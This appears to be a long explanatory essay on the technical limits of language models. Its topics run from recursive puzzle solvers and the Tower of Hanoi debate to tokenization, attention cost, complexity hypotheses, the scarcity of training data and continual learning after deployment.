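Smaller recursive models made more progress on puzzles. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model of June 2025 has 27 million weights in two parts, one updating quickly and the other slowly. After training on about 1,000 examples, it solved 55% of the very hard sudokus and 75% of the large mazes in its test sets. In October, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung replaced the two parts with a single two-layer network of at most 7 million weights, the Tiny Recursive Model. One version solved 87% of the sudokus, and a slightly different one solved 85% of the mazes. The network runs seven times per cycle, with three cycles per round and up to 16 rounds to improve its answer, so the computation passes through up to 2 × 7 × 3 × 16 = 672 layers.

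Large reasoning models had scored zero on both sets, but they hadn't trained on those puzzles, and the recursive models can't do anything except solve them. When ARC Prize tested the hierarchical model on ARC Prize's own puzzles, replacing the two-part design with an ordinary transformer of the same size made little difference, while repeatedly refining the answer made a lot. This refinement seems to matter more than the two-part design, which was inspired by fast and slow processes in the brain.

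But even 672 layers is a fixed number. A model with a constant number of internal loops stays within TC0, as He and colleagues point out, and so does a diffusion model that always takes the same number of steps. Extra filler tokens don't help either, because they only add parallel computation. The number of loops has to grow with the size of the problem. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2025 that logarithmic growth is enough for the cup problem, because the loops can carry out the pairing shortcut. Internal loops can therefore need far fewer steps than written reasoning, which gains nothing from a chain of logarithmic length.

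*The Lagrangian Brain* (November 2026) describes a circuit with no preset number of steps. It applies learned local prohibitions everywhere at once and keeps going until nothing changes. Training alternates between letting the circuit run freely, which strengthens the prohibition on every pattern it produces, and showing it real examples, which weakens the prohibition on every pattern in them. Only patterns that never occur in the examples stay forbidden. With 1,000 solved sudokus as examples, the share of its generated grids that were valid rose from 0% to 100% over 60 alternations. Sudoku's rules are unusually local, though, so this is still far from a language model.

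Some developers have instead built models that answer in a single pass. One is Jev, which the company TypeSafe AI introduced in September 2026. It is meant for jobs like sorting and routing messages, where a chain of thought would probably raise the cost with little benefit.

### Apple's puzzles

The best-known evidence that reasoning models break down on long problems is *The Illusion of Thinking*, which Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published in June 2025. They used four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The other three involve swapping coloured checkers along a line, ferrying people across a river under restrictions on who may be left with whom, and restacking blocks. The models had to list every move,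 and a simulator checked the lists.

On easy versions, ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on versions of medium difficulty. On hard versions, the accuracy of both fell to zero. As the reasoning models approached that point, they began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Supplying the Tower of Hanoi algorithm in the prompt hardly helped.

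To solve the Tower of Hanoi with n disks, the player must move the top n − 1 out of the way, move the largest, and then move the n − 1 back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so n disks take at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Ten disks take 1,023 and fifteen take 32,767.

Alex Lawsen replied within days in a short comment that listed Anthropic's model Claude Opus as its first author. He objected that the models had run out of room to write their answers, and that some had written that they were stopping to save space. He also pointed out that the river puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs of people with a boat that holds three, so Apple had marked models wrong for not solving it. Lawsen found, too, that models could write a short program that solves the puzzle with fifteen disks. He later described the comment as something of a joke and admitted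 that it contained errors, but the point about the river puzzle is correct.

Lack of space explains only some of the failures. If each move takes about ten tokens, fifteen disks need about 328,000 tokens, far more than the limit of 64,000. But ten disks need only about 10,000, and the models were already failing at that size. Marcus made the same counter-argument with eight disks, which take 255 moves. A model may use more tokens by listing the moves more than once while reasoning, but not enough to explain failure at eight disks.

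A Spanish group led by Iñaki Dellibarda Varela repeated two of the tests in July 2025. The model they used easily solved river puzzles with more than 100 pairs, as long as the puzzles had solutions. On the Tower of Hanoi, it still struggled at around eight disks, even when it could work in stages. The earlier failures on river puzzles were therefore mostly due to a fault in the test, but the Tower of Hanoi failures were real.

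The Tower of Hanoi failures don't demonstrate the TC0 limit because, unlike in the cups problem, each move can be worked out directly from its number. In binary, 12 is 1100, which ends in two zeros, so the twelfth move shifts the third-smallest disk. A similar rule gives the pegs. A shallow circuit can therefore compute any move without computing the earlier ones. The difficulty is producing a very long list of moves without an error. At 99.9% accuracy per move, a model completes ten disks 36% of the time and fifteen disks practically never. At 99.999%, it completes fifteen disks 72% of the time.

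In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues at Cognizant tested a way to correct a language model's slips on a long task. They split a twenty-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle into its 1,048,575 moves and gave each move to a fresh copy of a small language model, along with the current position and the strategy. Several copies voted on each move until one answer led by a set margin. The system made no mistakes. If each copy is right 99.9% of the time and an answer needs a lead of three votes, a wrong answer wins about once in a billion moves (the odds are 999³ to 1). The result shows that the length of a task doesn't by itself force language models to collapse, but it isn't evidence that a model can plan, because people supplied both the strategy and the way of dividing up the work.

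Apple's team didn't test people on the same puzzles, and few would get through 1,023 moves in their heads.

### Explaining a method and carrying it out

Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, argues that the trouble goes deeper than length. Asked whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11, Claude Sonnet 4 answered that 9.11 is larger and that the difference is 0.21. Yet it could explain how to compare decimals, and even used the same pair as a worked example with the right result. Zhang calls this a "computational split-brain syndrome" and traces it to three causes:

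1. A model represents a symbol by averaging over all the contexts in which it occurs, so "9.11" never settles into being purely a number.
2. The parts of the network that must produce new values can't carry out exact symbolic operations and only approximate them.
3. Next-token prediction treats an explanation of a method and an execution of it as two unrelated kinds of text.

The first explanation is plausible for this example. Version 9.11 of a program comes after version 9.9, and GPT-4o mentioned software versions when it made the same mistake. But training can correct mistakes caused by a misleading context, and comparing two short decimals takes too few steps for depth to be the obstacle.

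Zhang's second claim is too strong. Many networks are built from pieces that each compute a straight line, so they can't multiply arbitrary real numbers exactly. But arithmetic on written numbers needs exact results only for a small set of digits, which threshold circuits can handle. Training can also find a working method, as it did for the small transformer that learned clock arithmetic.

The claim about explanation and execution has more merit, because a model that has read a thousand descriptions of long division has had little practice at doing it, and predicting text does nothing to connect the description to the practice. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks supplies that practice. Zhang restricts the analysis to models without tools or help with reasoning. He expects newer reasoning models to have similar limits but does not test this. He accepts Li and colleagues' theorem that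 intermediate steps add computing power, yet calls such methods "compensatory rather than curative". That distinction matters for understanding how the network works, but much less for whether progress has hit a ceiling, since a person who needs pen and paper for long division can still do it.

### A limit on one pass

The theorem's conclusion about the cups depends on an unproved conjecture. The theorem applies to a fixed number of passes by a model with fixed depth and limited precision, not to a model that writes thousands of tokens before it answers. Experiments by He and colleagues are consistent with this limit on its scope. Without a chain of thought, extra layers only delay the failure, and accuracy on long inputs stays at the guessing rate. Letting the model write out its steps removes the failure.

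People have a comparable limit. In the 1980s the computer scientist Jerome Feldman noted that a neuron needs several milliseconds to respond and that people recognise a picture in about half a second, so the brain must do it in about a hundred consecutive steps. People also have to work through problems that take more steps in stages, often with notes.

The limit on a single pass is therefore architectural, and developers have already found a way around it. The workaround for the cups takes a few tokens per swap, far less than the doubling with every extra input that made parity impractical for perceptrons. Longer chains still take more money and time, which is a resource limit, and avoiding mistakes in them depends largely on training and checking. Neither chains nor loops help much with a problem whose shortest solution doubles in length with every added piece. For example, a hundred-disk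 Tower of Hanoi takes about 10³⁰ moves, too many for any person or machine to write down.

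## Tokens, attention and long inputs

Language models have failed at tasks that children can do, such as counting the r's in "strawberry". Many of these failures, which critics often cite as evidence that models can't reason, have more to do with how a model receives text, keeps track of word order and searches a long input.

### Letters the model never receives

A tokenizer might keep "strawberry" whole or split it into "straw" and "berry". Either way, the model receives an index number for each token, say 41,302 for "straw" and 19,772 for "berry", and looks up the list of numbers it has learned for that index. The number 19,772 doesn't show that "berry" has two r's. The model can account for them only if it has learned the spelling from its training text, and it then has to add them to the one r in "straw".

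Numbers cause a similar problem. Some tokenizers cut long numbers into groups of three digits, starting from the left. In 12345 + 678, the first number becomes "123" and "45", so "123" stands for 12,300 and doesn't line up with "678". Cutting from the right gives "12" and "345", and "345" does line up with "678". Those two add to 1,023, and carrying the 1 gives 13,023. In 2024 Aaditya Singh and DJ Strouse put commas into the numbers they gave to OpenAI's models, which forced the tokenizer to group digits from the right. Accuracy rose considerably with the same weights and sums, so the grouping had caused many of the errors. Other developers give every digit its own token.

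A more thorough repair is to drop the tokenizer and feed the model bytes, the units in which computers store text. An English letter takes one byte and a common Chinese character takes three. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes the conversion of a 27-billion-weight model from tokens to bytes, with these average scores on 15 tasks about Chinese characters:

| | Tokens | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Answering at once | 54.4% | 64.0% |
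| With a chain of thought | 87.8% | 89.1% |

Switching the model from tokens to bytes raised its score by about ten points when it answered without reasoning first. Letting the original model reason raised the score by more than thirty points, and switching to bytes then made little difference. The model evidently had much of the spelling information already but needed to reason in order to use it. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of bytes, because the conversion required further training. That training may also be why the byte model had less information about some characters than the original did.

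Switching to bytes didn't fix counting either. On tasks such as counting characters or finding the nth one, the original model scored 6% to 23% without a chain of thought, and the byte model scored 25% to 37%. *CharBench* (2025) similarly found that accuracy in English depended strongly on how often the letter occurred and only weakly on how the tokenizer had split the word. The usual explanation of the strawberry mistake, that tokens hide the letters, is therefore incomplete, because a model that can see every letter still has to count them.

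Bytes also don't seem to improve a model's general grasp of language. *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (2026) compared two 350-million-weight models on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The byte model scored 23.6% and the token model 24.0%. The initial scores, 29% and 9%, were wrong because the scoring code had mishandled a space.

The main drawback of bytes is length. The converted model's answers had two to four times as many units as the original's. Many byte-level models reduce computation by bundling bytes into word-sized groups in their middle layers, but *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) found that models without this bundling were consistently better at manipulating characters. One can also calculate exact byte probabilities from an ordinary model without retraining it, but in *TokSuite* (2025) this took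 several hours for 40 examples instead of a few minutes. If a user just wants to count letters, letting the model write and run a line of code takes much less computation.

### Keeping track of word order

A single attention step ignores word order unless something in the input marks it. Without such a marker, the full stop after "dog bites man" would receive the same mixture of information as the full stop after "man bites dog".

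Early transformers added a separate list of numbers for each position. If a model had learned lists for positions 1 to 1,024, it had none for position 1,025. Most recent models instead use rotary encoding, which Jianlin Su and colleagues introduced in 2021. It treats pairs of numbers inside the model like the hands of clocks, and turns each hand by an angle that grows with the token's position. When the model compares tokens at positions m and n, a hand that turns by θ per token contributes an amount proportional to

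cos((m − n)θ + φ)

where φ depends on the two tokens' content. Only the distance m − n matters, so the model can use what it has learned about neighbouring words anywhere in a text.

Long distances between tokens can still produce angles that did not occur in training. Suppose a slow hand turns by 0.01 degrees per token and the model trained on texts of 4,000 tokens. In training, that hand turned by at most 40 degrees. In a text of 16,000 tokens, it can turn by up to 160 degrees.

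Shouyuan Chen and colleagues at Meta measured the effect in 2023 on a LLaMA model that had trained on 2,048 tokens at a time. Its perplexity on books was about 7 at that length and over 1,000 at twice that length, so it was almost useless at predicting text. They fixed this by dividing every position by four, which puts token 8,192 where token 2,048 used to be and brings all the angles back into the range used in training. After at most 1,000 further training steps, perplexity at 8,192 tokens was again about 7.

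Some newer designs don't need this kind of repair. *Challenging Quadratic Attention* (Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues, 2025) describes a model called GLA that was trained on inputs of 2,000 tokens and ran on more than 20,000 without a significant rise in perplexity. This doesn't show that GLA uses the whole input, because a model that ignored everything except the last 2,000 tokens could achieve the same result. Testing that requires questions whose answers are far back in the input.

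### The cost of comparing every pair

In attention, each token has a query, a list of numbers representing the information relevant to it, and a key, a list representing the information it contains. The model scores a pair of tokens by multiplying each number in one token's query by the matching number in the other's key and adding the products. It compares each token with every earlier one, which takes about n²/2 comparisons for n tokens, so an input ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many.

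The whole bill grows more slowly at first, because the rest of the network does a fixed amount of work per token. In a standard transformer that represents each token with d numbers, the comparisons take roughly n/(12d) times as much computation as everything else. With d at 8,000, that gives:

| Input in tokens | Pairs compared | Comparisons' share of the work | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 million | 9% | 1 |
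| 100,000 | 5 billion | 51% | 18 |
| 1,000,000 | 500 billion | 91% | 1,034 |

Going from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens multiplies the cost by 18, and the next tenfold increase multiplies it by 56.

Long inputs also take memory, because the model must store the keys, and the information that goes with them, for the whole text. Fichtl and colleagues report that for 256,000 tokens this store takes 4 gigabytes in Jamba, which uses attention in only some of its layers, and 32 gigabytes in a comparable transformer.

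### Cheaper designs and what they forget

Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the others. One 2019 version needed about n√n comparisons for n tokens, a thousand times fewer than full attention at a million tokens. The model may, however, skip a token it needs.

Instead of storing earlier tokens, linear attention and state-space models such as Mamba update a fixed-size table of numbers as each token arrives. Each token therefore takes the same amount of computation at the end of a book as at the beginning. But if a text gives Anna's phone number and later corrects it, a simple linear model adds the new number to the old and may retrieve a blend of the two. DeltaNet, a newer version, first looks up what is stored under Anna's name and replaces it.

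No update rule can make a fixed-size memory hold everything. In *Repeat After Me* (2024), Samy Jelassi and colleagues proved this by counting. An 8-bit memory has 256 possible states, but there are 512 possible sequences of nine yes-or-no symbols, so at least two sequences must leave the memory in the same state. The model then gives the same output for both and copies at least one of them incorrectly. The same argument works for a memory of any fixed size. They also proved that a small transformer can copy texts exponentially longer than its own size, because its memory grows with the text.

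This limit is fundamental for anything with a fixed memory, including a person who has to recite a book without looking back, but it is very far off. The largest original Mamba model has about 5.2 million numbers in its memory, each stored in 16 bits. A random token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 16.6 bits, so the memory could in principle hold about five million tokens. Yet when Jelassi and colleagues asked models to look up numbers in a phone book, that Mamba did worse than a transformer a seventh of its size once the book had more than several dozen entries. The proof can't explain a failure that early, so Mamba must have been using its memory inefficiently. A different update rule or different training might improve that.

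Hybrids mix linear layers with full-attention layers. MiniMax-01, from early 2025, used full attention in every eighth layer because its linear layers were poor at retrieval. Kimi Linear used it in every fourth, as does Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5, released in February 2026. DeepSeek chose sparse attention for V3.2, in which a lightweight preliminary scan picks 2,048 earlier tokens for each new one, and Zhipu adopted the method for GLM-5 in 2026. MiniMax went back to full attention in every layer for M2 after finding that its hybrids did worse on multi-step reasoning. Hybrids also still need a lot of compute for very long texts, because each full-attention layer makes a hundred times as many comparisons when the text is ten times longer.

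### How accuracy falls with length

A model with full attention can reach every earlier token, but it may not pick out the right one. Attention turns scores into shares by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Suppose the one relevant token scores 8 points higher than all the others, which tie. Its share is

e⁸ / (e⁸ + n)

where n is the number of irrelevant tokens. That is 75% with 1,000 of them, 23% with 10,000 and 3% with 100,000. To keep its share at 75% in a text a hundred times longer, the relevant token needs a lead of 12.6 points instead of 8. Training can teach a model to make sharper distinctions, but only if it includes long texts that call for them.

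Ali Modarressi and colleagues measured the decline in 2025 with a test called NoLiMa. They hid a sentence in a long text, such as one saying that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and asked which character had been to Dresden. The question shares no important words with the sentence, so a model can't find the answer by matching words. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.3% on short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, a quarter of its advertised context window. Most of the other models they tested lost more than half their accuracy.

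Later models handle far longer inputs. In February 2026 Anthropic reported results on a test in which a long conversation contains eight similar requests and the model must find the reply to a particular one. At a million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76%, against 18.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released less than five months earlier. Opus 4.6 still did better on shorter inputs, scoring about 93% at 256,000 tokens. Anthropic hasn't published either model's design, so outsiders can't tell whether training or architecture made the difference. Such a large gain in under five months is hard to reconcile with a firm ceiling on long inputs, though the test involves finding a passage, which is easier than drawing a conclusion from fifty.

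### What a conditional proof is worth

In 2023 Feyza Duman Keles and colleagues proved that, if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) holds, computing attention for an input of n tokens takes roughly n² steps in the worst case, even if small errors are allowed. Under that hypothesis, no algorithm can be much faster on all inputs without allowing larger errors.

SETH is about satisfiability, the problem of setting n yes-or-no switches so that every condition on a list is met. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps. Faster methods exist when each condition involves only a few switches, but according to SETH their advantage disappears as the conditions get longer. For example, no method could solve the problem in 2^(0.99n) steps once the conditions were long enough.

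SETH is linked to attention through another problem, called orthogonal vectors. Given a list of N people and their hobbies, the task is to find out whether any two people have no hobby in common. Checking every pair takes about N² steps. Satisfiability can be turned into this problem by dividing the n switches into two halves, each with N = 2^(n/2) possible settings. Each setting is treated as a person whose "hobbies" are the conditions it leaves unmet. If two settings from different halves have no hobby in common, together they meet every condition. A method that needed only N^1.9 steps would therefore solve satisfiability in about 2^(0.95n) steps, and SETH would be false. With large enough scores, nearly all of a token's attention goes to its best match, so a fast way to compute attention would also be a fast way to find everyone's best match, and therefore the pair.

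SETH is now known to be false. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic independently found algorithms that solve satisfiability for conditions of any fixed length in

2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

steps, as Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, explain. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which is enough to refute both SETH and a weaker hypothesis, ETH. OpenAI checked its result in Lean. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed ETH in 1999, then helped to rewrite the proof, the first version of which Impagliazzo called completely unreadable, according to 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*.

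The attention bound holds up because it also follows from the hypothesis that solving the orthogonal vectors problem takes about n² steps, as Huang and Chen (2026) note in *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension*. That hypothesis remains open. Chukhin (2026) explains in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* that the new algorithms don't settle it, because a fast method for orthogonal vectors would give a fast method for satisfiability, but nobody knows how to go the other way. Chukhin also proved a version of the hypothesis outright for circuits of fixed depth built from simple logic gates. But one of the main reasons for believing the hypothesis is gone. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) offers a replacement by deriving the hypothesis from a new assumption about satisfiability, though researchers have had little time to try to refute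 that assumption.

Two other long-standing hypotheses were disproved in the same month. One held that 3SUM, which asks whether any three of n numbers add up to zero, needs about n² steps. The other held that finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of n points needs about n³ steps. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995 with an algorithm that Claude discovered. Their method doesn't speed up orthogonal vectors. Within weeks, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, found a different way to speed up 3SUM.

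*Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems* (2026) explains that the many reductions from 3SUM are still correct but no longer count as evidence that a problem is hard. A proof that a task is slow if a hypothesis holds is only as reliable as the hypothesis, and decades of failed attempts to refute this one were weaker support than most experts had thought. The result about tracking five cups in a single pass is conditional in the same way.

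But refuting a hypothesis doesn't necessarily make anything faster in practice. For a billion numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves less than 2% of the steps, even if the new algorithm has no extra overhead. The saving would reach half only with about 2^1250 numbers. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's satisfiability algorithm tries every setting unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, and the observable universe has only about 2^266 atoms. If the orthogonal vectors hypothesis were refuted in the same way, long inputs would take as much computation as before, though later algorithms might save more.

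Huang and Chen give a faster algorithm for exact attention that takes close to n steps for n tokens when each query and key has only two or three numbers. Real models often use 128 numbers, for which the steps grow as about n^1.97, compared with n² for standard attention. At a million tokens, the algorithm would save at most a third of the work, and its overheads would outweigh that saving.

The bound also describes the worst case, in which attention has to find a single match among many candidates. When all the scores are small, every token gets a similar share of the attention, and a good approximation takes little more than n steps. Sparse attention works because most tokens in ordinary text need only a few of the others, and a fast scan can usually pick them out.

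Some tasks may need all the comparisons, whatever the model's design. Josh Alman and Hantao Yu showed in 2025, under a similar hypothesis, that no method can reliably find the two most similar documents in a large collection in far fewer than n² steps. That limit would apply to state-space models, transformers and people alike.

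## Learning from little data and after deployment

A longer context window lets a language model use more of the information people give it, but the model keeps none of it after the conversation ends. Critics now rank this among the most important limits, along with the huge amount of text a model must be trained on before it is useful.

### What a child hears and what a model reads

The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, which comes to between 24 and 84 million by age twelve. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that SmolLM2, a small open model with 1.7 billion weights, was trained on 11 trillion tokens. At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 8 trillion words, roughly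 100,000 times the upper estimate for a twelve-year-old.

SmolLM2 also learned things that few children know, such as how to program, so it is fairer to compare people and machines on a single skill. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, an essay from November 2025, makes this comparison using AlphaStar, the StarCraft II program. After learning from recorded human games, AlphaStar played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. A professional who played 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35 would have 23 years of practice, so AlphaStar needed over 2,500 times as much.

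The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel notes in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that people need very little training to do useful work with today's robots by remote control, but developers have to visit a thousand homes to teach the robots to pick up dishes. The hardware is the same in both cases, so the difference must lie in the learner. However, the person steering the robot has already spent decades handling dishes.

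Defenders of current methods often reply that evolution did much of a child's learning in advance. But the human genome has about 3 billion letters, or about 750 megabytes, and only part of it concerns the brain. SmolLM2's training text takes up about 44 trillion bytes, nearly 60,000 times as much, so children can't inherit anything close to that much information. They could inherit a good prior and an efficient way of learning, but that supports the critics' view that people have a better learning method.

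Yann LeCun points out that children see far more than they hear. The two optic nerves have about two million fibres. If each carries one byte per second, a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has taken in about 115 trillion bytes, more than twice the amount of data used to train SmolLM2. But much of what the eyes send is repetitive, and children born blind still learn to talk at close to the usual age, so the amount of visual data can't be the main reason why children need so few words. Being able to act, ask questions and see what happens may help them more.

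### Whether human text will run out

The standard estimate of how much text is left comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, June 2024), which puts the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and for how often developers can usefully repeat it. If trends continued, language models would use the whole stock sometime between 2026 and 2032. It could happen sooner if developers trained models on far more text than is optimal for their size, which they do because small models are cheaper to run.

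The worry arises because training sets were growing by 200% a year, or tripling, while online text was growing by about 7%, according to Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* (April 2024). At those rates, a developer who started with 11 trillion tokens would need about 300 trillion three years later, when the stock of text would have grown by less than a quarter. Forecasts of when text will run out have varied a lot. Semafor reported that a Stanford study expected companies to run out within months, while Epoch AI, where Villalobos works, thought there would be enough for another five or six years.

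One in three new web pages shows signs of AI generation, according to research reported in *Creeping AI* (Jassem, 2026). If models train only on the output of other models, rare things gradually disappear. For example, a word that makes up one in every 1,000 words of the original text has a 37% chance of being missing from a 1,000-word training sample. If it is missing, no later model in the chain can recover it. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this kind of loss in language models in 2024. Developers can avoid most of this loss by keeping the original human text in the training data.

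### How much of the progress came from data

Patel and Han (2026) tried to measure how much improvements in data had contributed to pretraining in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took an openly published model recipe and a public dataset. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 and included changes to the network's design and training method. The first dataset, OpenWebText, had only about 9 billion tokens, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest datasets draw on the whole web and use a trained filter to choose the pages most likely to improve a model.

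Patel and Han trained models on combinations of recipes and datasets from different years, using up to 10¹⁹ operations. They couldn't compare the models by loss, because the training data differed, so they used ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple choice. At the largest size, newer data made training 12.0 times as efficient, so a model reached the same score with a twelfth of the computing power. Newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient.

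The experiment was small. Training SmolLM2 took about 10,000 times as much computing power as the largest of these runs. Patel and Han think data quality may matter less for large models, which can absorb a lot of mediocre text and still learn from the good parts. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on the same pages dozens of times. The experiment probably understates the value of better training recipes, whose main benefit may be to keep very large training runs from breaking down. The choice of test could also have favoured newer data, because a filter that selects pages for their effect on benchmark scores may pick text that resembles quiz questions.

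If data has been just as important for the largest models, a shortage would be serious. Patel and Han point out that developers can improve a fixed collection of text only so much by selecting from it. Pretraining would then slow down unless synthetic text (text written by models) could extend the supply, which Patel and Han did not test.

### Rewriting and rereading

Roberts and colleagues tested a common kind of synthetic text, made by a language model that rewrites web pages as tutorials, tables, question-and-answer lists, or mathematical explanations. One might expect any model that learns from this text to be no more capable than the rewriter.

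The researchers limited themselves to 5 billion tokens of human text and trained a rewriter on it. The rewriter learned to follow instructions from 1,000 documents rewritten by a stronger model, which were its only outside help. They then trained new models of the same size on mixtures of the original text and the rewrites. Models trained on the original text alone began to get worse after about three passes through it. Adding rewrites produced models that beat both the rewriter and the best result from human text alone, at every size from 550 million to 3 billion weights. The best share of rewrites rose with the amount of computation, from 13% to 71% for the largest model.

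The rewriter had little information beyond the original text, so the improvement probably came from training on the same facts in different words. A model trained on a page only in its original form can lower its loss by memorising the wording, which doesn't help with other pages.

In a larger test, a model with 22 billion weights was trained on plenty of human text plus 32% rewrites by SmolLM2. It predicted text better than SmolLM2 on 10 of 16 sources with a tenth of the computing power, though it was slightly worse on average. So the rewriter's ability doesn't strictly limit the model trained on its rewrites. But most of these results come from one collection of educational web pages, and rewriting helped less on another. They also don't show how far rewriting can stretch the text available to the largest models.

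Developers can also get more from each page without rewriting it. Simply repeating the data has limited value. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that further passes help less after about four, and eventually make almost no difference. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) looked for better ways to use a fixed 200 million tokens, assuming unlimited computing power. They used thirty times the usual weight decay, which pulls all the weights towards zero during training and so discourages memorising. They also averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. Together, these changes matched their baseline with about a fifth of the data.

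Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, also trained their models to predict the next token with some of the earlier tokens hidden. When added to strong weight decay, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much training text. The method takes extra computing power, and they tested it only on models with up to 1.4 billion weights.

Two hundred million tokens is about 150 million words, less than twice what a twelve-year-old in a talkative family has heard, so these experiments are close to a child's scale. Even if both gains multiplied in full, the combined gain would be less than sevenfold, whereas SmolLM2 was trained on 100,000 times as many words as a child hears. Researchers have shown that models can learn from less data, but they are far from closing the gap.

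The supply of human text is a resource limit, which rewriting existing text and improving training can ease. Models' need for so much text is a training limit, an architectural one, or both. It can't be fundamental, because children learn language from far fewer words. To test whether the architecture is responsible, researchers could train transformers on as much speech, video and interaction as a child gets, with unlimited computing power. If every model stopped improving far below a child's level, whatever its size and training method, the architecture would be the likely cause.

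### Why a deployed model stops learning

More public text wouldn't help with every skill. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* gives the example of psychotherapy, which has hardly any recordings because of privacy concerns. The same goes for confidential negotiations. People learn much of this kind of work by doing it, but a language model's weights normally stay fixed once it is in use. As the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* says, "When users are talking to the model, it isn't learning."

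AlphaStar had the same weakness. Some top players suspected that its win rate levelled off because the few hundred people at its level met it repeatedly and learned how to beat it, while AlphaStar stayed the same.

Richard Sutton finds it strange that the field needs a special term for continual learning. "All learning is continual," he says in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses one argument for his view, the "big world hypothesis". The hypothesis is that the world is far more complex than anything an agent can represent, so it will always seem to change unpredictably, and no fixed strategy will stay the best. This limit would apply to any agent of finite size. But it doesn't imply that new knowledge has to go into the weights, because a model can also look things up or read notes.

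### How a network forgets

The oldest technical obstacle to updating a deployed model is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier skills as it learns new ones. A network with two weights can show how this happens. It multiplies each of its two inputs by a separate weight and adds the results. In task A, both inputs are 1 and the right answer is 2. In task B, the first input is 1, the second is 0, and the right answer is 0.

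Both weights start at zero, and training on task A sets them to 1. The network then trains only on task B, and each step halves the error.

| Steps on task B | First weight | Second weight | Answer to B (should be 0) | Answer to A (should be 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.125 | 1.125 |
| many | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

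The network learns B and gets A wrong, although weights of 0 and 2 would solve both. Training on B doesn't raise the second weight, because the second input is always 0 in that task. If training alternates between the two tasks, the weights move towards 0 and 2. Researchers do the same in real networks by mixing old examples with new ones, which they call replay.

Forgetting is less severe in large models. Andrew Lampinen explains in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that in a wider network, different tasks tend to change different weights. In the example, the network would not have forgotten A if B had used its own weight. Language models also go through several very different stages of training, which would not work if each stage erased what the model had learned in the one before. Even when a network seems to have forgotten a task, its inner layers often retain much of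 the knowledge, and retraining the output layers can recover it.

Lampinen thinks the greater weakness is in building on earlier learning. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster and may understand the old ones better as a result. Language models have trained on a vast number of tasks, yet they don't reliably learn a new field that efficiently.

Companies also have practical reasons to keep the weights fixed. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that if user feedback changed a model immediately, malicious users could easily teach it to be racist, and well-meaning ones could make it forget its original training. Personal models would be expensive. When everyone uses the same weights, a chip can load them once and answer many people's requests together. At one byte per weight, each user's copy of a trillion-weight model would take up about a terabyte,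 and the chip would have to load it for that person alone.

### Whether notes are enough

Companies mostly get around fixed weights by storing text. According to the 2026 essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, memory features in Claude and ChatGPT summarise past conversations and add the summary to the start of new ones. Coding agents read files of project instructions, and other software searches stored documents or compresses long histories.

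Such notes can be very effective. With the same weights, GPT-6 Astra did far better on the ARC games when the software kept the model's earlier reasoning. Some benchmarks of continual learning measure only this kind of improvement. AI Engineer's *Continual learning* points out that the first version of CL-Bench tested saved conversations, retrieved memories and notepads, but no method that updates the weights. But collecting notes doesn't guarantee improvement. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* describes systems that collect logs and documents but are often "no better on day 500" than on the first day.

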